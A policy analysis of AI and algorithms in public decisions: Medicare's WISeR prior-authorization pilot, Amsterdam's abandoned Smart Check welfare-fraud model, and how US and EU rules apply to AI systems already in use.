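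Averages of this kind can hide harm to a small group. Fewer than one in ten of the patients studied used the ambulance service in any three-month period, and at most about 72 in every 1,000 would have lost their trips. If one in ten of those people had ended up in hospital as a result, there would have been about seven extra admissions per 1,000 patients, which ordinary variation between states could obscure. Widespread harm is unlikely, however, because the evaluators found no effect on any of several measures over several years.

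### Why WISeR needs its own evidence

In its request for applications, CMS cited the ambulance findings as evidence that prior authorization need not harm patients. The findings support that claim, but the regional Medicare contractors that reviewed ambulance requests were paid at cost and gained nothing by refusing a trip. WISeR's vendors earn money only from refusals, and the ambulance pilot provides no evidence about that incentive, which is what worries WISeR's critics most.

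Harm from WISeR would also be harder to see in Medicare's records. A kidney patient who misses dialysis may soon need hospital care, which the records will show, but a patient who doesn't get a back injection may spend months in pain without generating a claim.

CMS plans to look for hospital stays, emergency visits and deaths in WISeR too, and may look for substitutes such as surgery or new painkiller prescriptions. It considers measuring quality separately for each treatment infeasible. Its planned survey of patients and doctors covers topics such as how easily they could submit requests and whether they understood the decision, but the topics CMS lists do not include pain or the ability to walk.

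The states chosen for WISeR are better suited to an evaluation than those chosen for the ambulance pilot. CMS began the ambulance pilot in states with unusually high spending, where savings were likely to be larger than elsewhere. For WISeR, CMS said it chose states that it could readily compare with others, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026).

### Applying the three conditions to WISeR

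WISeR has probably reduced spending on the targeted treatments, since their use fell by about 16% relative to other states. But the Chief Actuary has to consider net spending, which includes payments to vendors and the cost of any care patients receive instead.

For example, if the refusal of a $400 injection stands, it might save $360 after the discount and earn the vendor $90, leaving a net saving of $270. If refused patients then cost Medicare an average of $270 more each, that net saving would be gone, but CMS would still owe the vendor $90.

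Some of that extra cost may come from people who never received a refusal. HPPR describes Mary Langley, a 70-year-old in Oklahoma who was worried about WISeR and preparing for a shoulder replacement earlier than she had expected. If many patients have operations sooner because they expect treatment to become harder to get, a count of refusals won't include that cost. The Chief Actuary would also have to exclude savings that come from the new price for skin substitutes, which CMS introduced separately.

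The quality condition is further from being met. Until someone finds out whether patients needed the care they did not get, the Secretary has little basis for expecting that quality would not decline in other states.

The remaining condition depends on what counts as denying or limiting a benefit. CMS can argue that WISeR does not deny any benefits, because the coverage rules are unchanged and a patient who does not meet them had no right to the treatment. The ambulance pilot met this condition even though contractors had refused some patients' trips, so the government evidently does not treat every refusal as a lost benefit.

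But that argument applies only to correct refusals. A patient who qualified for an injection, was refused and gave up has lost a benefit that Medicare promised her. Every reviewer makes some mistakes, so a sensible test would be whether WISeR stops more qualified patients from getting treatment than the ordinary process does. Contractors checked few claims before WISeR, so even a low rate of wrong refusals could mean that more qualified patients go untreated than before. The law would let the Secretary judge this condition without knowing how many refusals are wrong, but the Secretary can't judge it properly without that information.

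### Adding services and states during the test

CMS may be able to enlarge WISeR considerably without meeting any of these conditions. In its request for applications, CMS describes the 13 services as a limited first set and says it may add services, regions and vendors in later years.

The law's wording partly supports the view that this would need certification. The three conditions apply when the Secretary expands the "scope of a model that is being tested", and a pilot in 12 states has a larger scope than one in six. CMS could answer that it planned from the start to add services in phases, so each addition is part of the original test. It could also point out that the law lets the Secretary modify a test and sets no limit on a test's size. CMS's interpretation would probably prevail in practice, because courts cannot review the scope of a test. The ambulance pilot grew from three states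 to eight before anyone had certified it, although Congress had ordered the additions.

A planning document from June 2025 shows what CMS might add to WISeR. According to EFF, which obtained the document through its lawsuit, it lists services for which vendors would have to make decisions on a "more urgent or emergent basis". These are only ideas, but several conflict with the criteria CMS published that same month for choosing WISeR's services.

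| Possible addition | CMS's published criterion | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Air ambulance | Services should not be emergencies, and delay should not endanger patients | A patient may need the flight within minutes |
| Cancer treatment | Avoid linked treatments, such as those in oncology, where prior authorization may inhibit care | CMS gave cancer care as its own example of what to avoid |
| MRI scans | Services should not generally be the first test for a condition | For some conditions, a scan is an early step in diagnosis |
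| Medicines without public coverage criteria | Services should already have public coverage rules | Nobody outside could tell whether a refusal was correct |

In WISeR's first months, vendors missed a three-day deadline for treatments that CMS had chosen because they could be delayed. The medicines would cause a different problem because, without a public rule, a monitor has no standard to review against and doctors don't know what they have to prove.

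In April 2026, CMS delayed two of the original services, deep brain stimulation and a procedure for narrowing of the lower spine, to allow more time for "operational readiness", according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. It could also delay services over concerns about accuracy.

Adding states would also make the evaluation harder. Once a comparison state joins the pilot, evaluators can no longer use it to see what happens without WISeR. Staggered starts can be useful if CMS plans them, because each new state provides a before-and-after comparison while the others wait. But if CMS adds most of the comparison states at once, evaluators will have few states left for comparison.

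### The decision due before 2029

The vendors' first agreement period ends on December 31, 2028, and the second begins the next day. This is the best opportunity to change the programme before it ends in 2031. CMS could alter the payment formula or require access for an independent monitor without amending an agreement partway through, and a vendor that disliked the terms could leave.

The evidence may arrive too late. The first evaluation of the ambulance pilot appeared 38 months after the pilot began. At the same pace, the first evaluation of WISeR would appear in March 2029, two months after the new agreements take effect. CMS should therefore ask for an interim report by mid-2028, based on data through the end of 2027. Two years of data would be enough to measure wrong refusals, waiting times and most emergency care that follows a refusal, though not some long-term effects.

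Before signing the new agreements, the Secretary could also publish the finding that the law requires for a test to continue unchanged. This would make the overdue choice explicit. If the Secretary could not make that finding, the law would already require CMS to change WISeR or end it.

### GAO's ruling and the votes in Congress

Opponents in Congress have tried to stop WISeR by other means. The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule takes effect, and it lets Congress cancel the rule through special procedures. CMS did not send Congress the notice establishing WISeR under the Act. In December 2025 four Democratic senators asked GAO whether CMS should have done so, and requested a quick answer because the pilot was about to start, according to the Senate Finance Committee (2026).

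GAO answered on May 12, more than four months after the launch. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) rejects the health department's arguments that the notice was only guidance and that WISeR leaves everyone's rights unchanged because Medicare's coverage rules stay the same. Doctors in the six states cannot opt out of review, and the pilot transfers decisions from Medicare's contractors to companies that use new technology and earn money by reducing payments. GAO concluded that these changes could affect which claims Medicare pays. It did not find that vendors were wrongly refusing treatment, because its task was to assess what the notice could do before it took effect.

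By the same reasoning, a notice adding cancer treatment or six more states would probably be a rule too. CMS would have to send it to Congress first, so lawmakers would at least have a chance to reject the expansion.

The ruling did not suspend WISeR, but it allowed opponents to seek a vote on repeal. Democrats introduced repeal resolutions in both chambers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot*. Neither chamber had passed the House version by June 10, according to LegiList's *HJRES 187* (2026). The Senate version was on the calendar in early July, according to HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims* (2026). The president could veto a resolution that passed both chambers, and WISeR is his administration's programme.

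On June 9, the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment by voice vote that would bar CMS from using federal funds for WISeR or similar prior-authorization schemes in Original Medicare, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). The committee's vote does not make the amendment law. To cut off WISeR's funding, Congress has to prohibit the spending expressly. Leaving WISeR out of the annual budget would not be enough, because section 1115A already gives the Innovation Center $10 billion for each decade.

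None of these efforts had ended the pilot by November 2026, when TechTarget reported that doctors in the six states still needed approvals. The resolutions and the amendment would stop WISeR outright, so they don't suit a lawmaker who would let the pilot grow if it first proved accurate.

### Four conditions for enlarging WISeR

CMS or Congress could adopt conditions that fill the gaps in section 1115A. They should apply whenever CMS adds a service, state or vendor, even if it calls the addition part of the test. Possible wording might be:

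| Condition | What must be true before CMS enlarges the pilot |
|---|---|
| Published error rates | The monitor has published a full year's results for each vendor that would handle the new cases, and no more than 28 of 384 randomly chosen refusals were wrong |
| A working appeals route | Doctors and patients can appeal before treatment to a clinician outside the vendor, who decides within seven days, and at least half of all wrong refusals are put right within 30 days |
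| An independent monitor in post | The monitor has had full access to vendors' records for at least 12 months and still has the staff and money to continue |
| Suitable services | Every added service has a public coverage rule and can safely wait for a decision |

The limit of 28 is stricter than a threshold for penalties should be, because CMS should have good evidence that a vendor's decisions are acceptable before giving it more patients, whereas a penalty should require good evidence that they are bad. A vendor would have about a 4% chance of passing if 10% of its refusals were wrong, and about a 98% chance if 5% were. A new vendor would have no record, so CMS would have to start it on a small share of requests.

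Waiting to enlarge a pilot delays savings. Suppose CMS wants to add six states of similar size, where vendors would review another $600 million of care a year. If spending there fell by 16%, Medicare would avoid $96 million and keep about $72 million after paying the vendors. Waiting a year would forgo that $72 million. But if patients needed a quarter of the care they no longer received, $24 million of the $96 million would come from withholding treatment that Medicare had promised to cover.

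The delay can also be shorter than a year, because the monitor can collect its sample while CMS prepares the expansion. The pilot would keep producing savings in its existing states during that time. CMS took two and a half years after the Chief Actuary's certification to announce the ambulance expansion, so a year of sampling would not necessarily be the slowest step.

A vendor might try to meet the error limit by attributing its wrong refusals to missing documents. The monitor should publish the number of refusals for missing documents next to the error rate, and CMS should not enlarge the pilot if that number rises sharply while the error rate falls.

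An appeals route is easier to fake. For example, a vendor might make 1,000 refusals, 100 of them wrong, and only three people might appeal. If the outside clinician answers all three within seven days, CMS can report that every appeal met the deadline, although at least 97 mistakes remain. The sample condition therefore also counts how many wrong refusals are corrected through an appeal or a resubmission. The monitor would measure this by sampling refusals that were already 30 days old. A single vendor's sample would contain too few mistakes for a precise figure, so the monitor would have to combine results from all six vendors.

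Hearing appeals before treatment should delay few genuine savings. Medicare pays nothing for the treatment while the appeal is pending, and a wrong refusal produces no legitimate saving. However, appeals cost money to run, and outside clinicians will sometimes approve wasteful care. CMS would have to pay these clinicians the same amount whatever they decided.

If CMS were required only to have a monitor, it could appoint someone with no staff and no right to see the files. Requiring a year of access and published results makes that harder. But opponents of WISeR could then block its expansion indefinitely by refusing to fund the monitor. The Innovation Center could prevent this by paying for the work from its ten-year appropriation, since the basic sample would cost only about $920,000 a year. The money should not come from a share of WISeR's savings, because the monitor would then gain from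 refusals too.

Limiting the pilot to suitable services would give up some savings permanently. If CMS found widespread fraud in air ambulance flights, for example, it could not use WISeR to stop the fraud. It could still review those claims after the flights, when a delay would affect the company's payment but not the patient's survival.

CMS could put all four conditions into the 2029 agreements and the public notice that accompanies any expansion. But a later Secretary could drop them, and a court might refuse to hear a complaint about the change. Congress could make the conditions more durable by amending section 1115A to require a certification for any test that pays companies to refuse care. The inspector general would certify the error rates, as the Chief Actuary certifies the spending. To let patients enforce this requirement, Congress would also have to allow courts to check whether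 CMS had the certificate before it enlarged the pilot.

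## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot: wider use made to depend on test results

The conditions suggested for WISeR would keep that pilot from expanding until it had passed certain tests. Amsterdam ran a pilot on much the same principle in 2023. The city tried Smart Check, an algorithm for selecting welfare applications to investigate, on nearly 1,600 real applications, and dropped it when the city could not show that the algorithm treated groups fairly.

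The Dutch national government resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which it had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud after using an algorithm to build risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes how Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system for detecting welfare fraud.

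In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Investigators can request bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and the investigation may delay payments. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It expected to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases, and save €2.4 million a year. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to return the excess.

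### How Smart Check scored applications

Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, describes a procedure in which one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and someone in a different department then made the final decision.

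The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see how much a second address, for example, raised someone's score. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and the designers tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity.

Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in these data. First, staff had labelled each case as "investigation-worthy" or not, which the city admitted was partly subjective. Second, more than half of the cases had the "investigation-worthy" label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore learned from people the city had already found suspicious, but had to score everyone.

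### Advice that did not bind the city

Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city's executive responsible for social affairs, could have stopped the project at any stage. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved it. It is unclear whether an objection from any of them would have bound the city.

In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and the council thought that processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the council also objected to treating a person's year of birth as a sign of risk and to using algorithms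 on residents without democratic control.

The city removed age and some other inputs, but continued with the project. The council could only give advice, and it stopped taking part.

### Tests on past applications

In May 2022 the city tried its first Smart Check model on applications from the previous 11 months. Investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The model showed these biases without using nationality or gender, whereas *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), published that month, warns that bias often arises when a model does use sensitive information such as age or gender.

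The city also ran the test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens more often.

How biased the model looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants it flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
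| Share of all applicants it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of sound applications it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the third measure, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The second measure is also more practical than the fourth, because the city can calculate it by checking only the flagged applications, while the fourth requires knowing how many of the unflagged applications were sound.

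But the second measure can hide unequal treatment of people who did nothing wrong:

**Share wrongly flagged = share of applications that are sound × share of sound applications that the model flags**

The table implies that about 53% of the Dutch applications and 40% of the non-Dutch ones were sound. Suppose the city adjusted the model so that it wrongly flagged 15% of all applications in each group. It would then flag 28% of sound Dutch applications (15 ÷ 53) and 37% of sound non-Dutch ones (15 ÷ 40). The model would be fair by the city's measure, but a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would still be more likely to face an investigation than a Dutch applicant with one.

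When the groups' true rates differ, the formula shows that the second and fourth measures cannot both be equal across groups unless the model wrongly flags no one. A better model could still narrow both gaps, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in arguing that reducing bias by one definition invariably increases it by another in such cases.

### Reweighting the training data

The project team expected the city to cancel Smart Check if they could not correct the bias, so they changed how much each past case counted and retrained the model. They gave less weight to the cases of non-Western people whom staff had labelled investigation-worthy and more to the cases of those whom staff had not. They did the reverse for Western people.

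A standard formula for such weights is:

**Weight = number of cases expected if nationality made no difference ÷ actual number of cases**

For example, suppose that in 1,000 past investigations, staff labelled 240 of 400 non-Western people and 270 of 600 Western people as investigation-worthy, or 51% overall. If nationality made no difference, 204 non-Western people would have been labelled this way, so each of the 240 gets a weight of 0.85 (204 ÷ 240). Each of the other 160 gets a weight of 1.23. For Western people, the weights are 1.13 for those labelled investigation-worthy and 0.89 for the rest. After weighting, the rate is 51% in both groups.

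On past applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western people at almost the same rate. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had not tried to correct other disparities. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, published by the Dutch statistics office CBS, quotes a researcher who had reached a similar conclusion from a project that involved Amsterdam's city executive. He found that formulas meant to make an algorithm fairer do not always do so.

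### The live pilot

The city had been working on Smart Check for years when it told its elected council about the pilot in March 2023, the month it had planned to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, complained that the council was "being informed" and had no vote. The pilot ran from April to August according to Openresearch.amsterdam, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

During the pilot, a flag from the model could lead to a real investigation. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier performance on different applications.

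The journalists found that the model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and that its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' had been. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than others. It also wrongly flagged parents more often, but the city's bias analysis had not examined parents as a group.

According to Openresearch.amsterdam, however, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts could partly agree if by "fewer false positives" the city meant that a smaller share of flags were wrong. Suppose caseworkers flag 100 people, 55 of them wrongly, and the model flags 150, 80 of them wrongly. The share of wrong flags falls from 55% to 53%, but 25 more people face a needless investigation.

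The journalists' account is more detailed and relies on the city's own records. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual cases, so Lighthouse sent it the tests, and city staff ran them and returned the totals. Outsiders could therefore check the model without seeing anyone's file. However, the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, so small differences in the figures deserve little weight.

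### Why the bias came back in another form

The excess of flags is easier to explain than the new bias. Sound applications were much more common among live applicants than in the training data, so the same score meant less. A rough correction is:

**Real odds = odds implied by the score × (odds among live applicants ÷ odds in the training data)**

If half of the training cases and 7% of live applications deserved investigation, an application scoring 0.56 had real odds of (0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93), or about 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%. To flag only applications with at least an even chance of deserving investigation, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.93. Both estimates assume that the scores were accurate probabilities for the training data and that the two sets of cases were otherwise similar. Lighthouse Reports agrees that a higher cut-off could easily have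 reduced the number of flags. But it would also have selected a different group of people, so the city would have had to repeat its bias tests.

Lighthouse could not establish a definite cause of the bias. One possible explanation is that live applicants differed from earlier ones in ways that affected the groups unequally. Suppose the model wrongly flags 30% of people with complicated housing histories and 10% of everyone else. If half of the Dutch and half of the non-Dutch applicants in the past data have complicated histories, it wrongly flags 20% of each group. If the share then rises to 70% among Dutch applicants only, the same model wrongly flags 24% of them and still 20% of the others, which is no longer fair by the city's measure.

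Reweighting can also shift errors to other groups. Smart Check did not use nationality, so the new weights could only change how inputs such as addresses or earlier benefits affected the score. Those changes applied to everyone with the same inputs, whatever their nationality, which may be why the gap for parents grew.

Chance could also account for some of the reversal. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, about the first model's rate, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged about 132 women and 108 men. Even if the model treated the sexes equally, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in eleven. By the formula used earlier for WISeR's refusals, the city would have needed about 4,400 applications to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of this size. On these assumptions, "inconclusive" is a fair description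 of the result for women.

### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended ending the project. He argued that the algorithm risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Groot Wassink told the council he had decided to stop the pilot. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, he stopped it because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, which was a condition for continuing.

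Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and some of his colleagues wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have added roughly 3,800 to 6,400 applications, probably enough to show whether the gap between men and women was real. If the model had kept wrongly flagging 15% of applicants, it would also have wrongly flagged about 600 to 1,000 more people, though caseworkers would have made mistakes too.

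Council members asked for a technical session on the evaluation, which took place in March 2024. In April they agreed not to extend the pilot or develop the model further. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, later said the city would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants.

### Did the conditions work?

On one reading, Amsterdam's conditions for wider use worked, because the city tested Smart Check before relying on it, found a problem and stopped. If the city's account of the pilot is right, there is even stronger evidence that the condition on discrimination mattered, because the city gave up a model it believed was better than its caseworkers.

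The condition was badly designed if it required certainty. A test can show that a gap is probably smaller than some limit, but it can't show that there is no discrimination at all. The caseworkers would have failed that condition too. A workable condition would name the groups and the largest acceptable gap in advance. The choice of limit can change the result. If Amsterdam had accepted any ratio up to 1.25, the limit Britain's DWP uses for a "notable" difference, the 22% gap for women would have passed.

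The pilot can also be read as an experiment on people who needed money to live on. Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can only really be determined after it has occurred. That is partly true, but a model's scores can be discriminatory without officials treating people differently as a result. The city had already scored 11 months of applications without affecting anyone. It could have done the same with the reweighted model on newer applications, while caseworkers continued to decide whom to investigate. This might have revealed the new bias before the model affected anyone. The city should probably have tried this first, even though the trial would have been less realistic because investigators could not have questioned applicants or asked for bank records.

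The Participation Council's main objection would have remained even if every test had succeeded. At a fraud rate of 3%, about 48 of the 1,600 applications would have been fraudulent, and the city would have scored the other 1,550 or so people to find them. More accurate flags would have spared some of those people an investigation, but the algorithm would still have profiled all of them. De Zwart also questioned whether a government may judge people by the past behaviour of others. Elected politicians should decide that, and the city should have asked its council to vote on it before spending years on the model.

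The best argument against stopping the pilot comes from Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, who points out that stopping also meant returning to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch citizens. Caseworkers also judge applicants by past experience, and their reasoning is harder to inspect than a model's. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and said the council had always said so. This is a good reason to correct the caseworkers' bias, but a weak reason to use a model that might introduce a different bias. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times.

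### What made stopping possible

The pilot covered fewer than 1,600 applications because it was short, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model checked every application that came in during that time. Running the model on a random tenth of applications would have exposed fewer people to it and left the rest as a comparison group, although the city would have needed much longer to collect enough cases.

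The pilot's planned end date probably mattered more. The register listed the pilot as running from April to July, and Smart Check was out of use by September. When Groot Wassink announced his decision in November, he was refusing to restart it. The model screened no applicants while officials argued about the results, and anyone who wanted to continue had to persuade him. The city also still had caseworkers who could screen applications, so it didn't risk a backlog.

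City staff built the model, and no vendor stood to earn more from extra flags. Deloitte's contract was worth only €35,000, and the city put its other costs at about €500,000. The total investment it gave up was less than three months of the savings it had projected. There was still pressure to continue, because the staff who had worked on the model wanted another year.

The evidence that setting criteria in advance helped is mixed. The city chose its fairness measure before the pilot, which made it harder to switch to a more flattering one afterwards. It also set goals for the pilot, such as finding more unlawful applications, making fewer wrong flags and reducing bias. But as Openresearch.amsterdam describes them, these goals include no minimum improvement, so a slight one could count as success.

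Politics may have decided the pilot's outcome. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says officials ended the project as political pressure mounted. Groot Wassink told the council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. After the childcare scandal, a Dutch politician had more to lose by continuing with a suspect algorithm than by abandoning it. In a city without that history, the same test results might have led to another year of trials.

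## Laws that reach AI systems already in use

Amsterdam set its own conditions for Smart Check and could have dropped them. A law can make such conditions binding on an agency, but whoever writes it must decide how it applies to systems already in use. The US government gave agencies a year to make their existing systems comply or switch them off. The European Union will exempt many existing systems unless someone redesigns them, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. Canada gave departments until June 2026 to bring existing systems up to its latest requirements.

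### The American deadline

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies. On April 3, 2025, its director, Russell Vought, sent them memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). In it, he told agencies to adopt AI faster but also set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. The safeguards apply to new and existing systems, including those that contractors run for agencies.

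AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, health or access to government services. Vought listed uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as detecting benefit fraud, deciding who remains eligible for benefits and allocating care in public insurance.

| Safeguard | For a system already in use |
|---|---|
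| Testing before deployment | The test comes late, but the agency can use real past cases |
| Impact assessment | The agency must compare the AI with its existing processes, which the AI may have replaced |
| Ongoing monitoring | Can start at once |
| Training for staff who use the AI | Can start at once |
| Human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable | May need new software or more staff |
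| Human review and appeals | The agency can extend an appeals process it already has |
| Feedback from users and the public | Can start at once |

The agency comes closest to questioning a system's objective in the impact assessment, where it must state what the AI is for and measure its expected benefit. Someone who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment, but that person works for the same agency. The official responsible for the AI must see the reviewer's comments but can still accept the risk.

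The memorandum does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so none of the safeguards in the table would have applied to Robodebt's income averaging.

Agencies had 365 days to document that they had put the safeguards in place, and they had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply by April 3, 2026. At least on paper, Vought reversed the usual default for live systems by requiring agencies to show why they should keep running a system.

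An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must give written reasons, tell OMB within 30 days and renew the waiver every year. The agency must also publish a summary.

Pilot programs are exempt from the safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the safeguards "where practicable" and let people opt in and out "when possible". Vought set no maximum size or length for a pilot.

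The exemption also reduces what the public can learn. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires most agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses, including pilots, but they have to report on safeguards only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. An agency can therefore run a pilot that affects thousands of people for years without having to publish whether anyone tested it.

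### How agencies met the deadline

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that OMB's inventory, as updated on April 13, 2026, listed 3,611 federal uses of AI, of which agencies had classed 445 (about 12%) as high-impact. In 2024, under similar labels from the Biden administration, the share was about 16%. Agencies may have added many harmless tools, which would lower the share, but some also moved existing uses out of the high-impact category.

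For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies how they had complied. The Department of Veterans Affairs answered all nine safeguard questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to development or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply.

Other agencies complied partly or reclassified their tools. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department gave no information about appeals for two of its uses. The Department of Energy decided that two Microsoft Copilot tools were no longer high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. That may well have been right, since office assistants are seldom used to make decisions about people.

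The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no update when FedScoop published its findings. Justice and Homeland Security matter most because they had classed 36% and 23% of their uses, respectively, as high-impact. The departments may have had safeguards, but the public could not check without the missing paperwork. FedScoop also reported that the Small Business Administration published its 2025 inventory two months late, and that a government watchdog found it was the agency's first.

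Agencies rarely used waivers. The Department of Energy had one of the few, for a document-search tool that it did not class as high-impact. An agency must justify a waiver and renew it every year, so it has little reason to seek one if it can avoid a safeguard by deciding that the use is not high-impact or by calling it a pilot.

A completed inventory is also weak evidence of good oversight. Seven of the nine safeguard questions are multiple choice, and an agency can truthfully answer that it monitors a system even if it measures only how often the website is down.

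Enforcement depends on OMB, which is also pressing agencies to use more AI. A person harmed by a non-compliant system cannot rely on the memorandum in court, because it gives the public no rights. Other laws may still help, as they did when Michigan's software cut off people's food assistance.

### Is WISeR high-impact?

HHS listed nearly 450 AI uses in its 2025 inventory but classed only two as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. One would check the identity of adults applying to care for unaccompanied children, and the other is an identity-checking tool at CMS. HHS therefore does not treat WISeR, Medicare's prior-authorization pilot, as high-impact, although Vought's list includes allocating care in public insurance.

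HHS might argue that AI is not a principal basis for WISeR's decisions. CMS maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. Human oversight does not automatically exempt a system, but Vought accepts that AI can be part of a process without being a principal basis for the result. HHS used the principal-basis test to exempt software that extracts details from reports about separated families.

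The argument fits refusals better than approvals. Software from Humata, the vendor in Oklahoma, approves some requests without any human decision, so its output is the entire basis for those approvals. The definition covers any significant effect, so it would not be enough for CMS to reply that an approval harms nobody. Software that approves one patient's request at once while another patient waits for a clinician affects access to care.

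HHS could also call WISeR an exempt pilot because it covers only six states, but the program lasts six years and doctors in those states cannot opt out. If six years counts as a limited duration, an agency could run almost any system as a pilot until the contract expires. Agencies must still apply the safeguards to exempt pilots where practicable, and it would be practicable to have a few hundred files a year checked independently.

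### Europe's exemption for older systems

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including systems used to decide on public benefits or select people for jobs. These requirements cover areas such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. A later EU law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the requirements and rewrote Article 111 of the Act, which deals with older systems.

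| High-risk system | When its operators must comply |
|---|---|
| New system for uses such as benefits or hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| New system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
| Any other older system | Only after a significant design change |

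AI systems for benefits and hiring count as "older" if they were on the market or in service before 2 December 2027. Before the amendment, the cut-off was 2 August 2026, as the earlier text in the European Union's *Article 111, EU AI Act* shows. Systems introduced in the 16 months between those dates now count as older too. A town that switches on a fraud model on 1 December 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, but if it switches the model on two days later, it must comply immediately. The Act's outright bans, such as the one on certain kinds of social scoring, apply to older systems as well.

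The Act's list of high-risk uses includes benefit systems used "on behalf of" public authorities, but the wording of the 2030 deadline refers only to systems intended to be used "by" them. A contractor that runs its own software for an agency, as WISeR's vendors do, could argue that its older system has no deadline. A court might reject that argument because it would let an agency escape the law by outsourcing.

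The law firm Cobalt points out that the amended law does not define a substantial design change. The preamble to the original Act helps somewhat by equating a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects whether the system complies or that alters its purpose. But that definition refers to changes the provider did not foresee in its initial assessment under the Act, and old systems never had such an assessment.

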